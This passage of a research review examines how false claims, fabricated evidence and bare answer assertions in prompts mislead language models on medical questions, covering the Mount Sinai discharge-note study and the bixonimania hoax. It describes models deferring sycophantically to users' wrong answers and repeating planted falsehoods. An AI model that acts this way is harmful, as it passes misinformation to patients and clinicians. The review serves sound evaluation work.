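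### A false hint that names the correct option

The wording of a false claim could favor one format. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, told eight models that other physicians had ruled out one option, which was the correct one. The prompt then asked them to "choose the correct answer accordingly". On MedQA, GPT-4o was the most susceptible, and commercial models generally lost more accuracy than small open ones, some of which became more accurate.

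In the preprint, Lim and colleagues attributed these gains to confused reasoning and suggested that the small models had less training in pleasing users. In the later journal version, they offer a simpler explanation, that the prompt made the models more likely to choose whichever option it named. When the prompts no longer had this effect, the gains disappeared.

The preprint illustrates the confusion with a man who takes medication for schizophrenia and has a milky discharge from his nipples. The question is which of five drugs is *not* likely to be the cause, and the correct answer is bromocriptine. Llama-3-8B received a prompt saying that expert physicians had ruled out bromocriptine. The model chose bromocriptine, then explained that the physicians had ruled out this drug as a cause, so the model had to look for another option.

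The explanation contradicts the answer, but this is a poor example of a misleading hint. The question asks which drug is not the cause, so if bromocriptine has been ruled out as a cause, it is the correct answer and the hint reveals it.

An open format would make this problem worse. A model given a list of options can already see the correct answer, but without a list it has to come up with the answer itself, and a hint that rejects the correct answer also names it. The same hint might seem less harmful in the open format only because it revealed more. Oh and colleagues avoided the problem by having the physician recommend a wrong option instead of rejecting the correct one.

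Lim and colleagues also found that confident statements did more damage than tentative ones, but their labels are inconsistent. In the main text, "ruled out" is the confident wording and "might not be" the tentative one, while a list of prompts in the supplement has them the other way round. If the results use the supplement's labels, the wording that did more damage was actually the tentative "might not be".

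### Having to choose an answer

Many closed tests offer no way to express doubt. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025), the prompt contains a false document, an instruction to answer from it, and the words "You must select one option. Do not add any explanation." A model misled by the document will give the same answer as one that would otherwise reject it but follows the instruction to answer from it.

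An "unsure" option would separate some of these cases, but it would make accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose a model that must choose an answer after a false claim gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. With an "unsure" option, it gets 52 right and 18 wrong, and is unsure about 30. Its accuracy is 8 points lower, even though it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers.

Whether the extra option is an improvement depends on what happens next. If each "unsure" costs a fraction $c$ of what a wrong answer costs, the option is worthwhile when

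$$18+30c<40,$$

which means that $c$ must be below about 0.73. A doctor who checks every unsure answer would probably prefer the version with the option, but not every user would. Researchers should therefore report the shares of correct, wrong and unsure answers separately.

Adding such an option doesn't guarantee that models will use it. In ReMedQA, GPT-5-mini chose "None of the provided options" only 64% of the time when it was correct, and MedGemma only 6%, even though nobody had argued for the wrong options. All three medically trained models did worse on this version than the general models they were based on. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may lead models to assume that a correct answer is always on the list.

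"None of these" also differs from "unsure" because it means that every listed answer is wrong. A model that is uncertain between a correct diagnosis and a false one supported by the prompt would have no reason to choose it.

An open answer format lets a model object to a request, but some models do so only when the prompt allows refusal. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested requests that wrongly treated the brand-name and generic versions of a drug as different medicines. The models could match nearly all the names correctly, yet GPT-4o and GPT-4 complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt allowed refusal, GPT-4o rejected 31 and GPT-4 rejected 32. The two Llama models' responses hardly changed.

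A model's willingness to answer is not a reliable sign that it knows the answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* let models say "I don't know" to medical questions and found no significant correlation between how often they attempted an answer and how accurate they were. It also cites earlier evidence that some models have difficulty abstaining on yes/no questions.

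Researchers can examine what the model writes instead of adding options. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) turns wrong options from multiple-choice questions into passages that argue for them. It then examines whether a model defers to the passage, disputes it or shows signs of recognizing the conflict.

A grader has to check for these differences, though. Bondarenko and Viehweger's grader checked only whether an answer meant the same as the expert's, so it could give the same "no" to an answer that repeated the false context and to one that questioned the context but reached no conclusion.

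## Explanations for the effects of evidence and answer options

Zhao and Yang's explanation, that an abstract or a list of options may weaken a false claim, leaves open how either one would do so. An abstract could simply strengthen the case for the correct answer, or it could also make the model rely less on the claim. A list could protect a model by ruling out some wrong answers, or harm it by including the one that the claim supports. It's also possible that neither matters much, and that the damage depends on how relevant the claim is to the question. Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, but they predict different results:

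| Mechanism | Prediction | Direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A true passage adds support for the correct answer | Accuracy rises with and without a false claim, and the claim divides the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both cases | Strong |
| A true passage competes with the claim for the model's reliance on its prompt | The claim's effect on the odds changes when a passage is present, and depends on the order and amount of text | Some, mostly from small models |
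| A list removes the wrong answers that aren't on it | A claim for an unlisted answer does less damage with a list than without one | Partial, because the tests always included the list |
| A list gives a false claim an option to point at | A claim for a listed answer does more damage with a list than without one | Partial, for the same reason |
| Relevance drives the damage, and structure doesn't | Closely related claims do more damage, and adding a passage or a list changes nothing | Strong for relevance, none for the part about structure |

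### A toy model

In an illustration with invented numbers, the correct answer has a weight of 0.5, the only wrong answer on the list has a weight of 0.2, and all the unlisted wrong answers together have a weight of 0.3. The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the total weight of the answers the model is allowed to give. In an open format, the model can give any of these answers, so the correct answer has a probability of 0.50. In a closed format, the model can't give the unlisted answers, so the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

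A false claim multiplies the weight of the answer it supports by 7.4. Language models score every possible continuation and turn the scores into weights by exponentiating them, so this is the same as adding 2 to one score ($e^2\approx 7.4$). If the claim supports the listed wrong answer, the correct answer's probability becomes

$$P_{\text{open}}=\frac{0.5}{0.5+7.4\times 0.2+0.3}=0.22,\qquad P_{\text{closed}}=\frac{0.5}{0.5+7.4\times 0.2}=0.25$$

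A true passage multiplies the weight of the correct answer, here also by 7.4. These are the probabilities of a correct answer in every combination:

| | Open, no passage | Closed, no passage | Open, true passage | Closed, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Claim for an unlisted answer | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Claim for the listed wrong answer | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

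The list fully protects the model against a claim for an unlisted answer. When the claim supports the listed wrong answer, the model is slightly more accurate with the list than in the open format (0.25 compared with 0.22), but its accuracy falls much further, by 46 points instead of 28. The claim also reduces the odds of a correct answer more with the list, dividing them by 7.4 instead of 3.6. The odds fall less in the open format because the model can also give unlisted wrong answers, which the claim does not support.

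In the closed format, the passage halves the drop in accuracy caused by the false claim, from 46 percentage points to 23. But the claim still divides the odds of a correct answer by 7.4, because the passage changes only the correct answer's weight and the claim changes only the wrong answer's. If starting accuracy is high enough, a passage that only adds support for the correct answer will always seem to reduce the claim's effect when measured in percentage points, but never when measured in odds.

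Competition works differently. Suppose the prompt can shift the logarithm of the odds by at most $B$ in either direction, and that a true passage gets a share $s$ of the model's reliance when a false claim is also present. Without the passage, the claim lowers the log odds by $B$. With it, the claim lowers them by

$$B-\big[sB-(1-s)B\big]=2(1-s)B$$

If $B$ is 2 and the passage gets three quarters of the reliance, the claim divides the odds by only 2.7. If they share the reliance equally, the factor is 7.4, the same as if the passage only added support. If the passage gets a quarter, the factor is 20. Competition therefore reduces the claim's effect on the odds only if the passage gets more than half of the reliance, and a passage that gets little of it can increase that effect.

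### Does a true passage do more than add support?

Support alone could explain some of the earlier results. When protection is measured in odds, a helpful document gave none against a mistaken user in the Waterloo experiment, and correct documents gave GPT-4o none in HealthContradict. By the same measure, correct documents did protect the six models in Han and colleagues' study, which support alone can't explain.

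Text can also weaken the effect of a false statement without giving the correct answer. Fouilhé and colleagues put extra text between a false statement about a country's capital and the question. In Pythia, a family of older open models, true statements about other countries' capitals made the models repeat the false capital less often, and longer lists had a larger effect. A Wikipedia description of the country with its capital removed also reduced this repetition. A paragraph about plant cells raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, so the greater distance between the false statement and the question can't explain the reductions. The reductions look like the result of competition between the added text and the false statement, although a description of a country could also help a model recall its capital.

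One true argument among several false ones can greatly reduce a model's errors. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 400 history, government and philosophy questions that it had answered correctly with high confidence, adding arguments for one wrong option that supposedly came from other models. When one of these arguments supported the correct answer instead, Llama's error rate fell by 54 to 73 percentage points. The dissenting argument both supports the correct answer and breaks the unanimity, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

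*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at how models divide their reliance among passages. Part of its dataset adds fabricated evidence, with experimental-style citations, to real scientific evidence about a claim. On these misinformation questions, GPT-5 scored 61.5%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Llama-3.1-8B 27.5%.

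In a separate set of summarization tasks, the first passage contributed an estimated 69% of Llama's answer when the passages described different people or things with the same name. These items had about three passages each, so an equal share would have been about a third. When the passages gave differing opinions, the first contributed an estimated 35%, compared with an equal share of about 22%. Shuffling the passages didn't remove the preference for whichever came first.

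They then tried to correct the imbalance by changing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They recorded these activations for each passage alone and for all the passages together. Moving the combined activations toward the average of the separate ones raised Llama's accuracy on the misinformation questions from 27.5% to 35.4%. However, a simpler method that only increased reliance on the whole context raised it to 31.8%, so a better balance between passages may account for only about half of the gain.

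### What the list removes and what it adds

The toy model predicts that a false claim for an unlisted answer does no damage in a closed format. Manczak and colleagues found that such claims still lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average, though this was less than the loss from claims for a listed option. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by almost nothing when the researchers only asked it to double-check, so the text about the unlisted diagnosis must have caused its larger loss.

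One explanation is that the text also made the correct answer look less likely. If a claim halved the correct answer's weight in the toy model, its probability in the closed format would fall from 0.71 to 0.56, even though the claim supported none of the listed options. Another is that the text led the model to the listed option most similar to the unlisted diagnosis. Either way, a list offers less protection than the toy model suggests. It is unknown how much protection it offers, because Manczak and colleagues didn't give the models the same text without the options.

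Plenty of evidence shows that a claim can push a model toward an option on the list. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) placed "I believe the right answer is" and the letter of a random wrong option before MMLU questions. Seven small open models agreed with the user on 63.7% of questions on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The models would have chosen some of these wrong options even without the claim.

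It made little difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. But changing "I believe" to "They believe" reduced agreement, which may partly explain why models in the MedMisBench experiments discounted beliefs that the prompt attributed to a patient.

None of this shows that the list makes such claims more powerful. Bondarenko and Viehweger found a larger drop on yes/no questions, which fits the toy model, while Gupta and colleagues found similar shifts in both formats for Llama-3.1-8B, which does not. However, each study used different questions for the two formats.

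### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

A false statement can give a reason for a wrong answer or just name it. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two on 8,627 MedMisBench questions in September 2026. They took the fabricated medical sentence for one wrong option and wrote a second sentence that named the same option without any reason. In one item, they paired the false claim that a certain segment of the liver drains into the left bile duct system with "The correct answer is D." If the original sentence cited a guideline or a patient, so did the second sentence.

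The table shows how often each model chose the option that the false sentences supported, in percent:

| | No added sentence | Fabricated evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12 | 63 | 73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 43 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 21 | 49 |

The assertion worked better on all three models, and the difference was largest for GPT-5.4, the most accurate of them. Perhaps a strong model can often detect that a medical sentence is false or irrelevant, but has nothing to check in a sentence that only names a letter. The model may also treat that sentence as an answer key, in which case it would be following an apparent instruction without necessarily adopting a false belief about the liver.

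Both sentences support the same listed option and differ only in content. The comparison shows that a false statement can mislead a model without any medical content, as long as it identifies an answer. The effect may not require a list of options, since "The correct answer is lupus" would also identify an answer in an open format.

The order varies between experiments. In Manczak and colleagues' test, a passage of medical text misled GPT-4.1 far more than a senior clinician's stated preference did. The passages were longer than the single sentences in MedMisBench and came in a second message, after the model had answered.

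Kumarappan and Mujoo's results suggest that misinformation is most persuasive when it combines reasons with an assertion. Three anonymous arguments for a wrong option changed 36% of Llama's correct answers, and a user's forceful assertion changed 44%. Following the three arguments with a line saying that all of them agreed on the answer raised the share changed from 36% to 81%.

### When the false sentence takes effect

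Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined the point at which a false sentence affects a model's written reasoning. They used the small DeepSeek model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. They selected 40 traces that ended at the false option without ever mentioning the false sentence, 20 for fabricated evidence and 20 for assertions. For each trace, they

1. cut it off after the first four sentences, then after eight, and so on
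2. pasted the beginning of the trace after the same question, this time without the false sentence
3. had the model finish the reasoning 30 times and counted how often it chose the false option.

Since the false sentence is no longer in the prompt, it can affect the answer only through the reasoning the model has already written. If the first few sentences of that reasoning are enough to make the model choose the false option, the false sentence had already influenced them.

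With fabricated evidence, the median trace reached a 50% chance of the false answer 35% of the way through, compared with 72% for a bare assertion. The evidence seems to change the model's reasoning about the case from early on, while the assertion may leave most of the reasoning unchanged and mainly affect the conclusion.

Another 40 traces, in which the model had resisted the false sentence, gave a similar result. This time Linzmayer and Elhadad pasted the beginnings of the traces after the prompt that contained the false sentence, and measured how much of the trace was needed to lower the chance of the false answer to 50%. It took 0.29 of the trace with evidence and 0.55 with assertions, a barely significant difference (p = 0.046).

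The analysis lacks an important control: traces from clean prompts that reach the same wrong option without any false sentence. Most reasoning commits to an answer near the end, so these traces might also pass 50% at around 0.72, in which case the late rise after an assertion would not be specific to assertions. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge this. The early rise with evidence is harder to dismiss because it differs clearly from the rise in the assertion traces, but its size is also uncertain without clean traces.

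The 40 traces are also unusual because the selection excluded every trace that mentions the false sentence, and most of the model's traces do. Questions on which the false sentence raised the rate of the false answer by 20 points or less were excluded too. The result therefore applies to hidden influence in one small model, on questions where the influence was strong.

Research on how models choose from lists suggests one reason why an assertion might act late. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a model's choice from its activations. In two small models, the probes could identify the chosen option's position just after the last option on the list, but could identify its letter only just before the answer. When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters, the early signal followed the option's content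 and the late signal followed the letter.

"The correct answer is D" supplies a letter, so it could affect this last step even if the model has judged the options correctly. This is speculative, because Wong and colleagues didn't test false statements and their models answered without writing any reasoning. If asserting the words of an option instead of its letter took effect as early as fabricated evidence does, the letter probably causes the delay.

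### Who appears to supply the false document

How much a model relies on a text may depend on who seems to have supplied it. Chat systems mark each message as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* tested multiple-choice questions with a false paragraph supporting one wrong option, and placed the same paragraph in either a user message or an assistant message.

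The study compared four open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Its measure, the misinformation susceptibility rate (MSR), has the same definition as TASR. These are average MSRs over its three sets of questions, in percent:

| | Before tuning: user's message | Before tuning: assistant's message | After tuning: user's message | After tuning: assistant's message |
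|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.1 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.0 | 80.9 | 77.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.9 | 61.8 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.5 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 73.8 |

Before tuning, all four models were more easily misled by the assistant's message than by the user's, and tuning reversed this for three of them. The study treats the fourth, Qwen, as an exception, but Qwen moved in the same direction. The assistant's message still misled it more after tuning, but the gap shrank from 11 points to 3.

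Tuning also made every model 16 to 31 points more likely to follow a false paragraph from the user. Part of this increase may be better compliance with instructions, because the prompt told the models to answer from the document. The untuned models also had no chat format, so one had to be made up.

Kumarappan and Mujoo got nearly the opposite result. Their false arguments changed 76% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers when they came in the user's message, and about 98% when they came in the assistant's own messages or as the output of a tool. Across four model families and three conditions, the untuned models changed at least as many correct answers as the tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Unlike the instruction-tuning study, theirs compared tuned and untuned models on the same questions and didn't tell the models to answer from a document. Fouilhé and colleagues found no consistent effect.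 Further training reduced Qwen3 models' reliance on stored knowledge by 13 points on average, and increased that of the instruction-following Ministral-3 models by 21 points.

It therefore isn't clear whether tuning makes models easier to mislead in general, but the speaker can matter. GPT-4o followed the false paragraph on 56% of one set of questions when it came from the user, but on 28% when it came from the assistant. An experiment on evidence passages should keep each text in the same kind of message throughout, or the effect of the speaker could be mistaken for an effect of the passage.

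Instructions can also change how much a model relies on a document. The instruction-tuning study added an instruction to use the model's own knowledge if the document seemed incorrect. On the same set of questions, this lowered GPT-4o's MSR by 69% and GPT-4o mini's by 20%, but hardly affected the open models. The main text gives these figures as percentage points, but they must be relative, because GPT-4o's average MSR was only about 44% before the change. Where the added instruction was enough to make a model ignore a false document, the model still had its stored knowledge and had been at least partly doing what the original prompt asked.

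### Conflicts inside the model

A model's activations can show a conflict between the prompt and its stored knowledge even when its answer does not. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe can detect such conflicts with about 80% accuracy at layer 13 of LLaMA-3-8B, which processes text in 32 successive steps called layers.

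Yang and colleagues also used probes on model activations to detect conflicts between passages in one prompt. For most types of conflict, the probes scored a conflicting prompt higher than a consistent one more than 85% of the time. The models still often answered such questions wrongly, so the information was present in their activations but didn't determine their answers. A probe might also succeed by detecting another difference between the two versions of a prompt, such as the style of the fabricated evidence.

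In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) went beyond detection and changed the activations. They took the average difference between a model's activations for a question alone and for the same question with a false passage. Adding this difference while the model processed the false passage made it rely more on stored knowledge, and subtracting the difference made it rely more on the passage. On one dataset, adding the difference raised the share of answers that matched stored knowledge from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma-2-9B.

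Lou and colleagues describe this as a choice between conflicting sources, not just sensitivity to context. Their controls only partly support this description. When they calculated the difference using irrelevant passages, which don't conflict with anything, it still produced about half to four fifths of the increase in answers from stored knowledge on four datasets. Much of what they found probably controls how strongly the model uses any accompanying text.

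Such a setting would help explain the trade-off between following sound evidence and resisting false evidence. Lou and colleagues used the same direction to make Llama follow retrieved documents more closely. Its score rose from 62% to 82% on a test with counterfactual documents, where following them counts as success. When a prompt contains both a true passage and a false claim, the same change couldn't help a model choose between them, because it would increase reliance on both.

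The toy model assumes that a false claim raises the weight of a wrong answer without changing the weight of the correct one. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) similarly argue that the false claim does not erase the correct answer. When three small models switched from a correct MMLU answer to a false one, the claim had shifted their activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that represents the correct answer, with cosines between −0.06 and −0.15. Erasing the correct answer would have produced a cosine close to −1.

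This evidence is weaker than it seems, because nearly any change in the activations would appear to be at a right angle. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. The cosines Zhang and Lin found are all negative and further from zero than chance would produce, which suggests that the false claims did shift the activations slightly away from the correct answer.

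Other studies found clearer signs of suppression. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B normally began to favor the correct option at around layers 16 to 19. When the user had stated a wrong opinion, this preference never formed, and the model began to favor the user's option at about layer 19. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the effect of their false arguments to layers 14 to 18 of the same model, and concluded that the arguments weakened the features that normally lead to the correct answer. If false claims generally do this, a list of answer options can't protect a model completely, because a claim can lower accuracy without supporting any of the listed options.

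The experiments that changed activations all used small open models, because researchers can't access the activations of commercial ones. Most also used simple facts or general exam questions. None compared a false claim's effect on activations with and without an evidence passage, or with and without a list of answer options. They therefore describe how models handle conflicting information but don't test the effect of task structure.

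### Relevance and plausibility

Relevance is the most directly supported explanation for why some false statements do more damage than others. The support comes from Becker and colleagues, who compared false passages about the question with false passages from other questions.

How well a false statement is written also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (word pieces) that elaborated on it. This made the false answer more likely in all 31 models they tested, with a median increase of 19 points. Unrelated text of similar length had no consistent effect outside the Pythia family, and in some models it made the false answer much less likely.

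*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the differing results of two earlier studies to the quality of the evidence. In one, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in a passage. In the other, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. Sun and colleagues also found that less plausible passages reduced accuracy less on questions that call for stored knowledge. *Three Regimes* reports that in their study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on such questions fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the conflicting passage was highly plausible.

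These results don't show that structure is unimportant. To show that, an experiment would have to add a passage or a list while keeping the false statement the same, and find no change in the damage. The closest test, by Fouilhé and colleagues, suggests that structure does matter. They kept a false statement about a capital fixed and changed only the wording of what followed, from a question to an unfinished sentence such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This changed the share of answers that Qwen3-14B drew from stored knowledge by up to 95 percentage points. Completing a sentence is a different task from answering a question, even when both require the same fact, and in most models tested, the form of the task mattered more than the fluency or length of the false text.

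## False statements in clinical notes and public chatbots

Exam questions are convenient for experiments, but few people use models to answer them. A doctor may ask a model to check a discharge summary, and a patient may describe symptoms to a chatbot. These tasks often have no list of answers, and the document the model reads may itself contain the error. Studies of such tasks are more realistic than exam-based tests but usually less controlled.

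### One fabricated recommendation per note

The largest of these studies is the source of the advice about cold milk. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, published it in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. They used three kinds of text, which *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary for health managers, describes in some detail:

| | Discharge notes | Social media posts | Vignettes |
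|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Real notes from an intensive care database | 140 posts from two public forums | 300 short cases written by physicians |
| Source of the false claim | Two physicians inserted one recommendation per note | The post already contained it | The physicians built it into the case |
| Accepted after a plain request | 46.1% | 8.9% | Low |

The models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 plain prompts, or 31.7%, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) presents hospital notes as raising the rate from 32% to almost 47%, but the 32% is an average that already includes the notes and depends on how many prompts used each kind of text. If the rate for vignettes was close to the rate for posts, about three fifths of the prompts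 used notes, and equal numbers of notes, vignettes and posts would have averaged about 21%.

Mount Sinai mentions nine models and more than a million prompts in the study, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reprints a comment from The Lancet, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The prompt counts are probably compatible. Each text appeared once with a plain request and ten times with a persuasive framing, for a total of about 1.7 million prompts. Each prompt led to one question about misinformation and one about logical fallacies, for a total of about 3.5 million questions.

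### What counts as accepting a claim

The models in this study had to accept or reject a text, not treat a patient or summarize a record. Science-Based Medicine, a website that reviews medical claims, quotes one of the plain prompts: "Review the following recommendation and indicate if it contains any medically incorrect information." Although the documents were realistic, this was a closed format with two answers. Failing to flag the advice about milk counted as accepting it.

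Failing to flag an error is different from changing a diagnosis. The study has no attack success rate because the models gave no earlier answer to change. A model that overlooks the advice about milk might never recommend milk to a patient who asks about bleeding, and a model that flags the advice during a review might still copy it into a summary when nobody has asked it to look for errors. Sakib and colleagues found a similar mismatch with exam questions. The test measured detection, although Mount Sinai describes the problem as models passing on a lie. Models could repeat false statements in summaries more or less often than they fail to flag them.

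Every text in the test contained something false, so a model could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Suppose one model flags 90% of altered notes but also 80% of accurate ones, and another flags 60% of altered notes and 5% of accurate ones. The first scores better, with a susceptibility of 10% against the second's 40%. But in a hospital where one note in a hundred contains a dangerous error, the second model would raise about five false alarms per hundred notes and the first about 79, so many that most doctors would soon stop reading its warnings.

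When Omar and colleagues asked whether the plain prompts contained a logical fallacy, some models wrongly answered yes up to 62% of the time. Dennstädt points out in *Medical False Statements* that one medical model, MediPhi, had a susceptibility of 0% only because it refused to answer almost everything.

The persuasive framings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Telling a model that many people supported the recommendation lowered acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%. The framing may have helped the models spot errors or made them suspicious of any recommendation. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the same framing on sound recommendations.

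Two of the ten framings raised acceptance slightly, to 35% with an endorsement from a senior clinician and to 34% with a warning that ignoring the advice could have serious consequences. Authority had a far larger effect on exam questions in MedMisBench, where the standard prompt included no instruction to look for errors.

The wording of the questions may also have affected the comparison. The question in the plain prompt quoted above is whether anything is incorrect, while in an example with the senior clinician it is whether the statement is correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would reject more claims under the first prompt and accept more under the second, regardless of any influence from the clinician.

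### Does a real note make a false sentence more believable?

Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between 46.1% for notes and 8.9% for posts seems to support this. Science-Based Medicine goes further and describes the posts as the same false claims in a more casual style.

The notes and the posts contained different false claims, however. The physicians made up the recommendations in the notes, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The posts contained rumors already in circulation, including one about rectal garlic and one that equated certain foods with prescription blood thinners. Training data probably contains many refutations of popular health myths, but nobody had written a refutation of the citrus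 rule, which two physicians had just invented. The citrus rule also sounds like advice a hospital might give a patient. Part of the gap could therefore come from the claims rather than the documents around them.

The vignettes are also evidence against an explanation based on style alone. Physicians wrote them to be realistic and clinically relevant, but the models accepted few of their false claims. If professional language were enough to mislead a model, the models should have accepted many of these claims too.

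A note is also more like a case description in MedQA than a PubMedQA abstract, which provides evidence. It describes the patient but contains no evidence on whether milk helps a bleeding esophagus. The true instructions around the false one do little to contradict it and may make it look routine.

Researchers could test whether a clinical note makes models more likely to accept a false statement by presenting the same fabricated sentence alone, in the original note, in an unrelated patient's note and in a forum post. If models accepted the sentence more often in the original note than in the unrelated one, that would suggest that its fit with the patient's case matters. If both notes raised acceptance equally, the format or the surrounding instructions would be the more likely cause.

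According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*, Omar and colleagues conclude that safety depends less on a model's size than on "fact-grounding and context-aware guardrails". This goes beyond what they tested, because none of their three kinds of text came with a guideline or trial report that a model could use to check the claim. The study therefore did not measure grounding in that sense.

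Larger models seemed to accept fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The now-old GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and the small Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6%. Exceptions included the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B, which did very well, and the medically trained models, which generally did worse than general-purpose ones. Because the 20 models varied so much in size, their average is a poor guide to any system a hospital would buy today.

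### Made-up terms and a made-up disease

In an earlier study, from August 2025, some of the same researchers gave chatbots fictional patient cases that contained invented medical terms. The models often described nonexistent conditions, symptoms or treatments in detail, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*. A one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced these errors. The models could have challenged the terms in their own words, but often didn't. Stored knowledge is of limited help here because a model can recognize that an invented term is unfamiliar but has no correct description to compare with a false one.

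In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something similar on the public internet. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes how the team invented a condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens for too long and rubbing one's eyes, and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. Nature reported the story in April 2026 under the headline "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real".

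The fakes were not subtle. Mind Matters, an online magazine, lists some of the clues:

- The lead author worked at the nonexistent Asteria Horizon University in "Nova City, California".
- The acknowledgements thanked a professor at the Starfleet Academy.
- Funding came from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation.
- The text itself stated that the entire paper was made up.

Even the name was a clue, since the ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry and not to eye conditions.

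Within weeks, major AI systems were describing bixonimania as a real condition. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* names ChatGPT and Gemini among them. Three researchers in India also treated the condition as real, citing the fake preprints in a paper in the journal Cureus, which later retracted it, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. The preprint server no longer carries the two preprints.

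The case shows that a chatbot can repeat a falsehood from a public document without anyone attacking the chatbot directly, but it is unclear how the chatbots got the false text. A chatbot may have found the preprints through a web search, which would put the false text in its prompt, or they may have been in its training data. The early answers probably came from web search, because developers usually take longer than a few weeks to train a model on new text and release it. Later answers could have come from either source.

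It is also unclear how many of the answers depended on the preprints. The 2025 study found that models elaborate on medical terms that appear in no publication, so a chatbot might have described bixonimania even if nobody had uploaded the preprints. Asking the chatbots about a second invented name, kept off the internet, would have provided a baseline. An answer that repeated a specific detail from the preprints would be better evidence that the chatbot had used them than one that only treated the disease as real.

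The failure may have been less serious than the clues in the text make it look. Search tools often return only a title and a short extract, so a chatbot may never have received the line saying the paper was made up. If it did receive the full text, the error is more serious, because that line was enough to reject the paper without any medical knowledge.

### Auditing chatbots that the public uses

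In February 2025, a team led by a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested public chatbots more systematically. They asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok the same 10 questions in each of five areas: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that about half of the answers were problematic, meaning they could plausibly direct an ordinary user to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

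The audit included both closed and open questions, but its definitions rule out a fair comparison of the two formats. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), a closed question often had one correct answer in line with the scientific consensus, while an open question typically asked for a list of several items, any of which could be problematic. If each item had an independent 10% chance of being problematic, 41% of five-item lists would contain at least one, compared with 10% of single answers, even if the chatbot were equally easy to mislead in both formats.

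The researchers also worded the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation. Without neutral versions of the same questions, the audit can't show how many of the bad answers were due to the wording.

Auditors of public chatbots usually can't see the developer's hidden instructions or everything that a search tool added to the prompt, so they can't remove a false passage and ask again, as researchers can in a laboratory experiment. Developers also keep updating their products, and Girish Nadkarni, another senior author of the discharge-note study, told HCPLive that performance can shift over time as a result. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood in February and rejects it in May may have a new model, a new filter or just a better search result. Nobody can repeat the original bixonimania test under that name, because the web is now full of articles about the hoax.

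### Drug advertisements

The best-controlled study close to ordinary use is about advertising, which isn't necessarily false. In *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, Omar and colleagues tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 physician-written cases. In the main experiment, a model chose one of four drugs for a patient. It saw the case either alone or immediately after a real advertisement for one of the drugs. The advertisement was clearly labeled as paid content and described the product without asking the model to recommend it.

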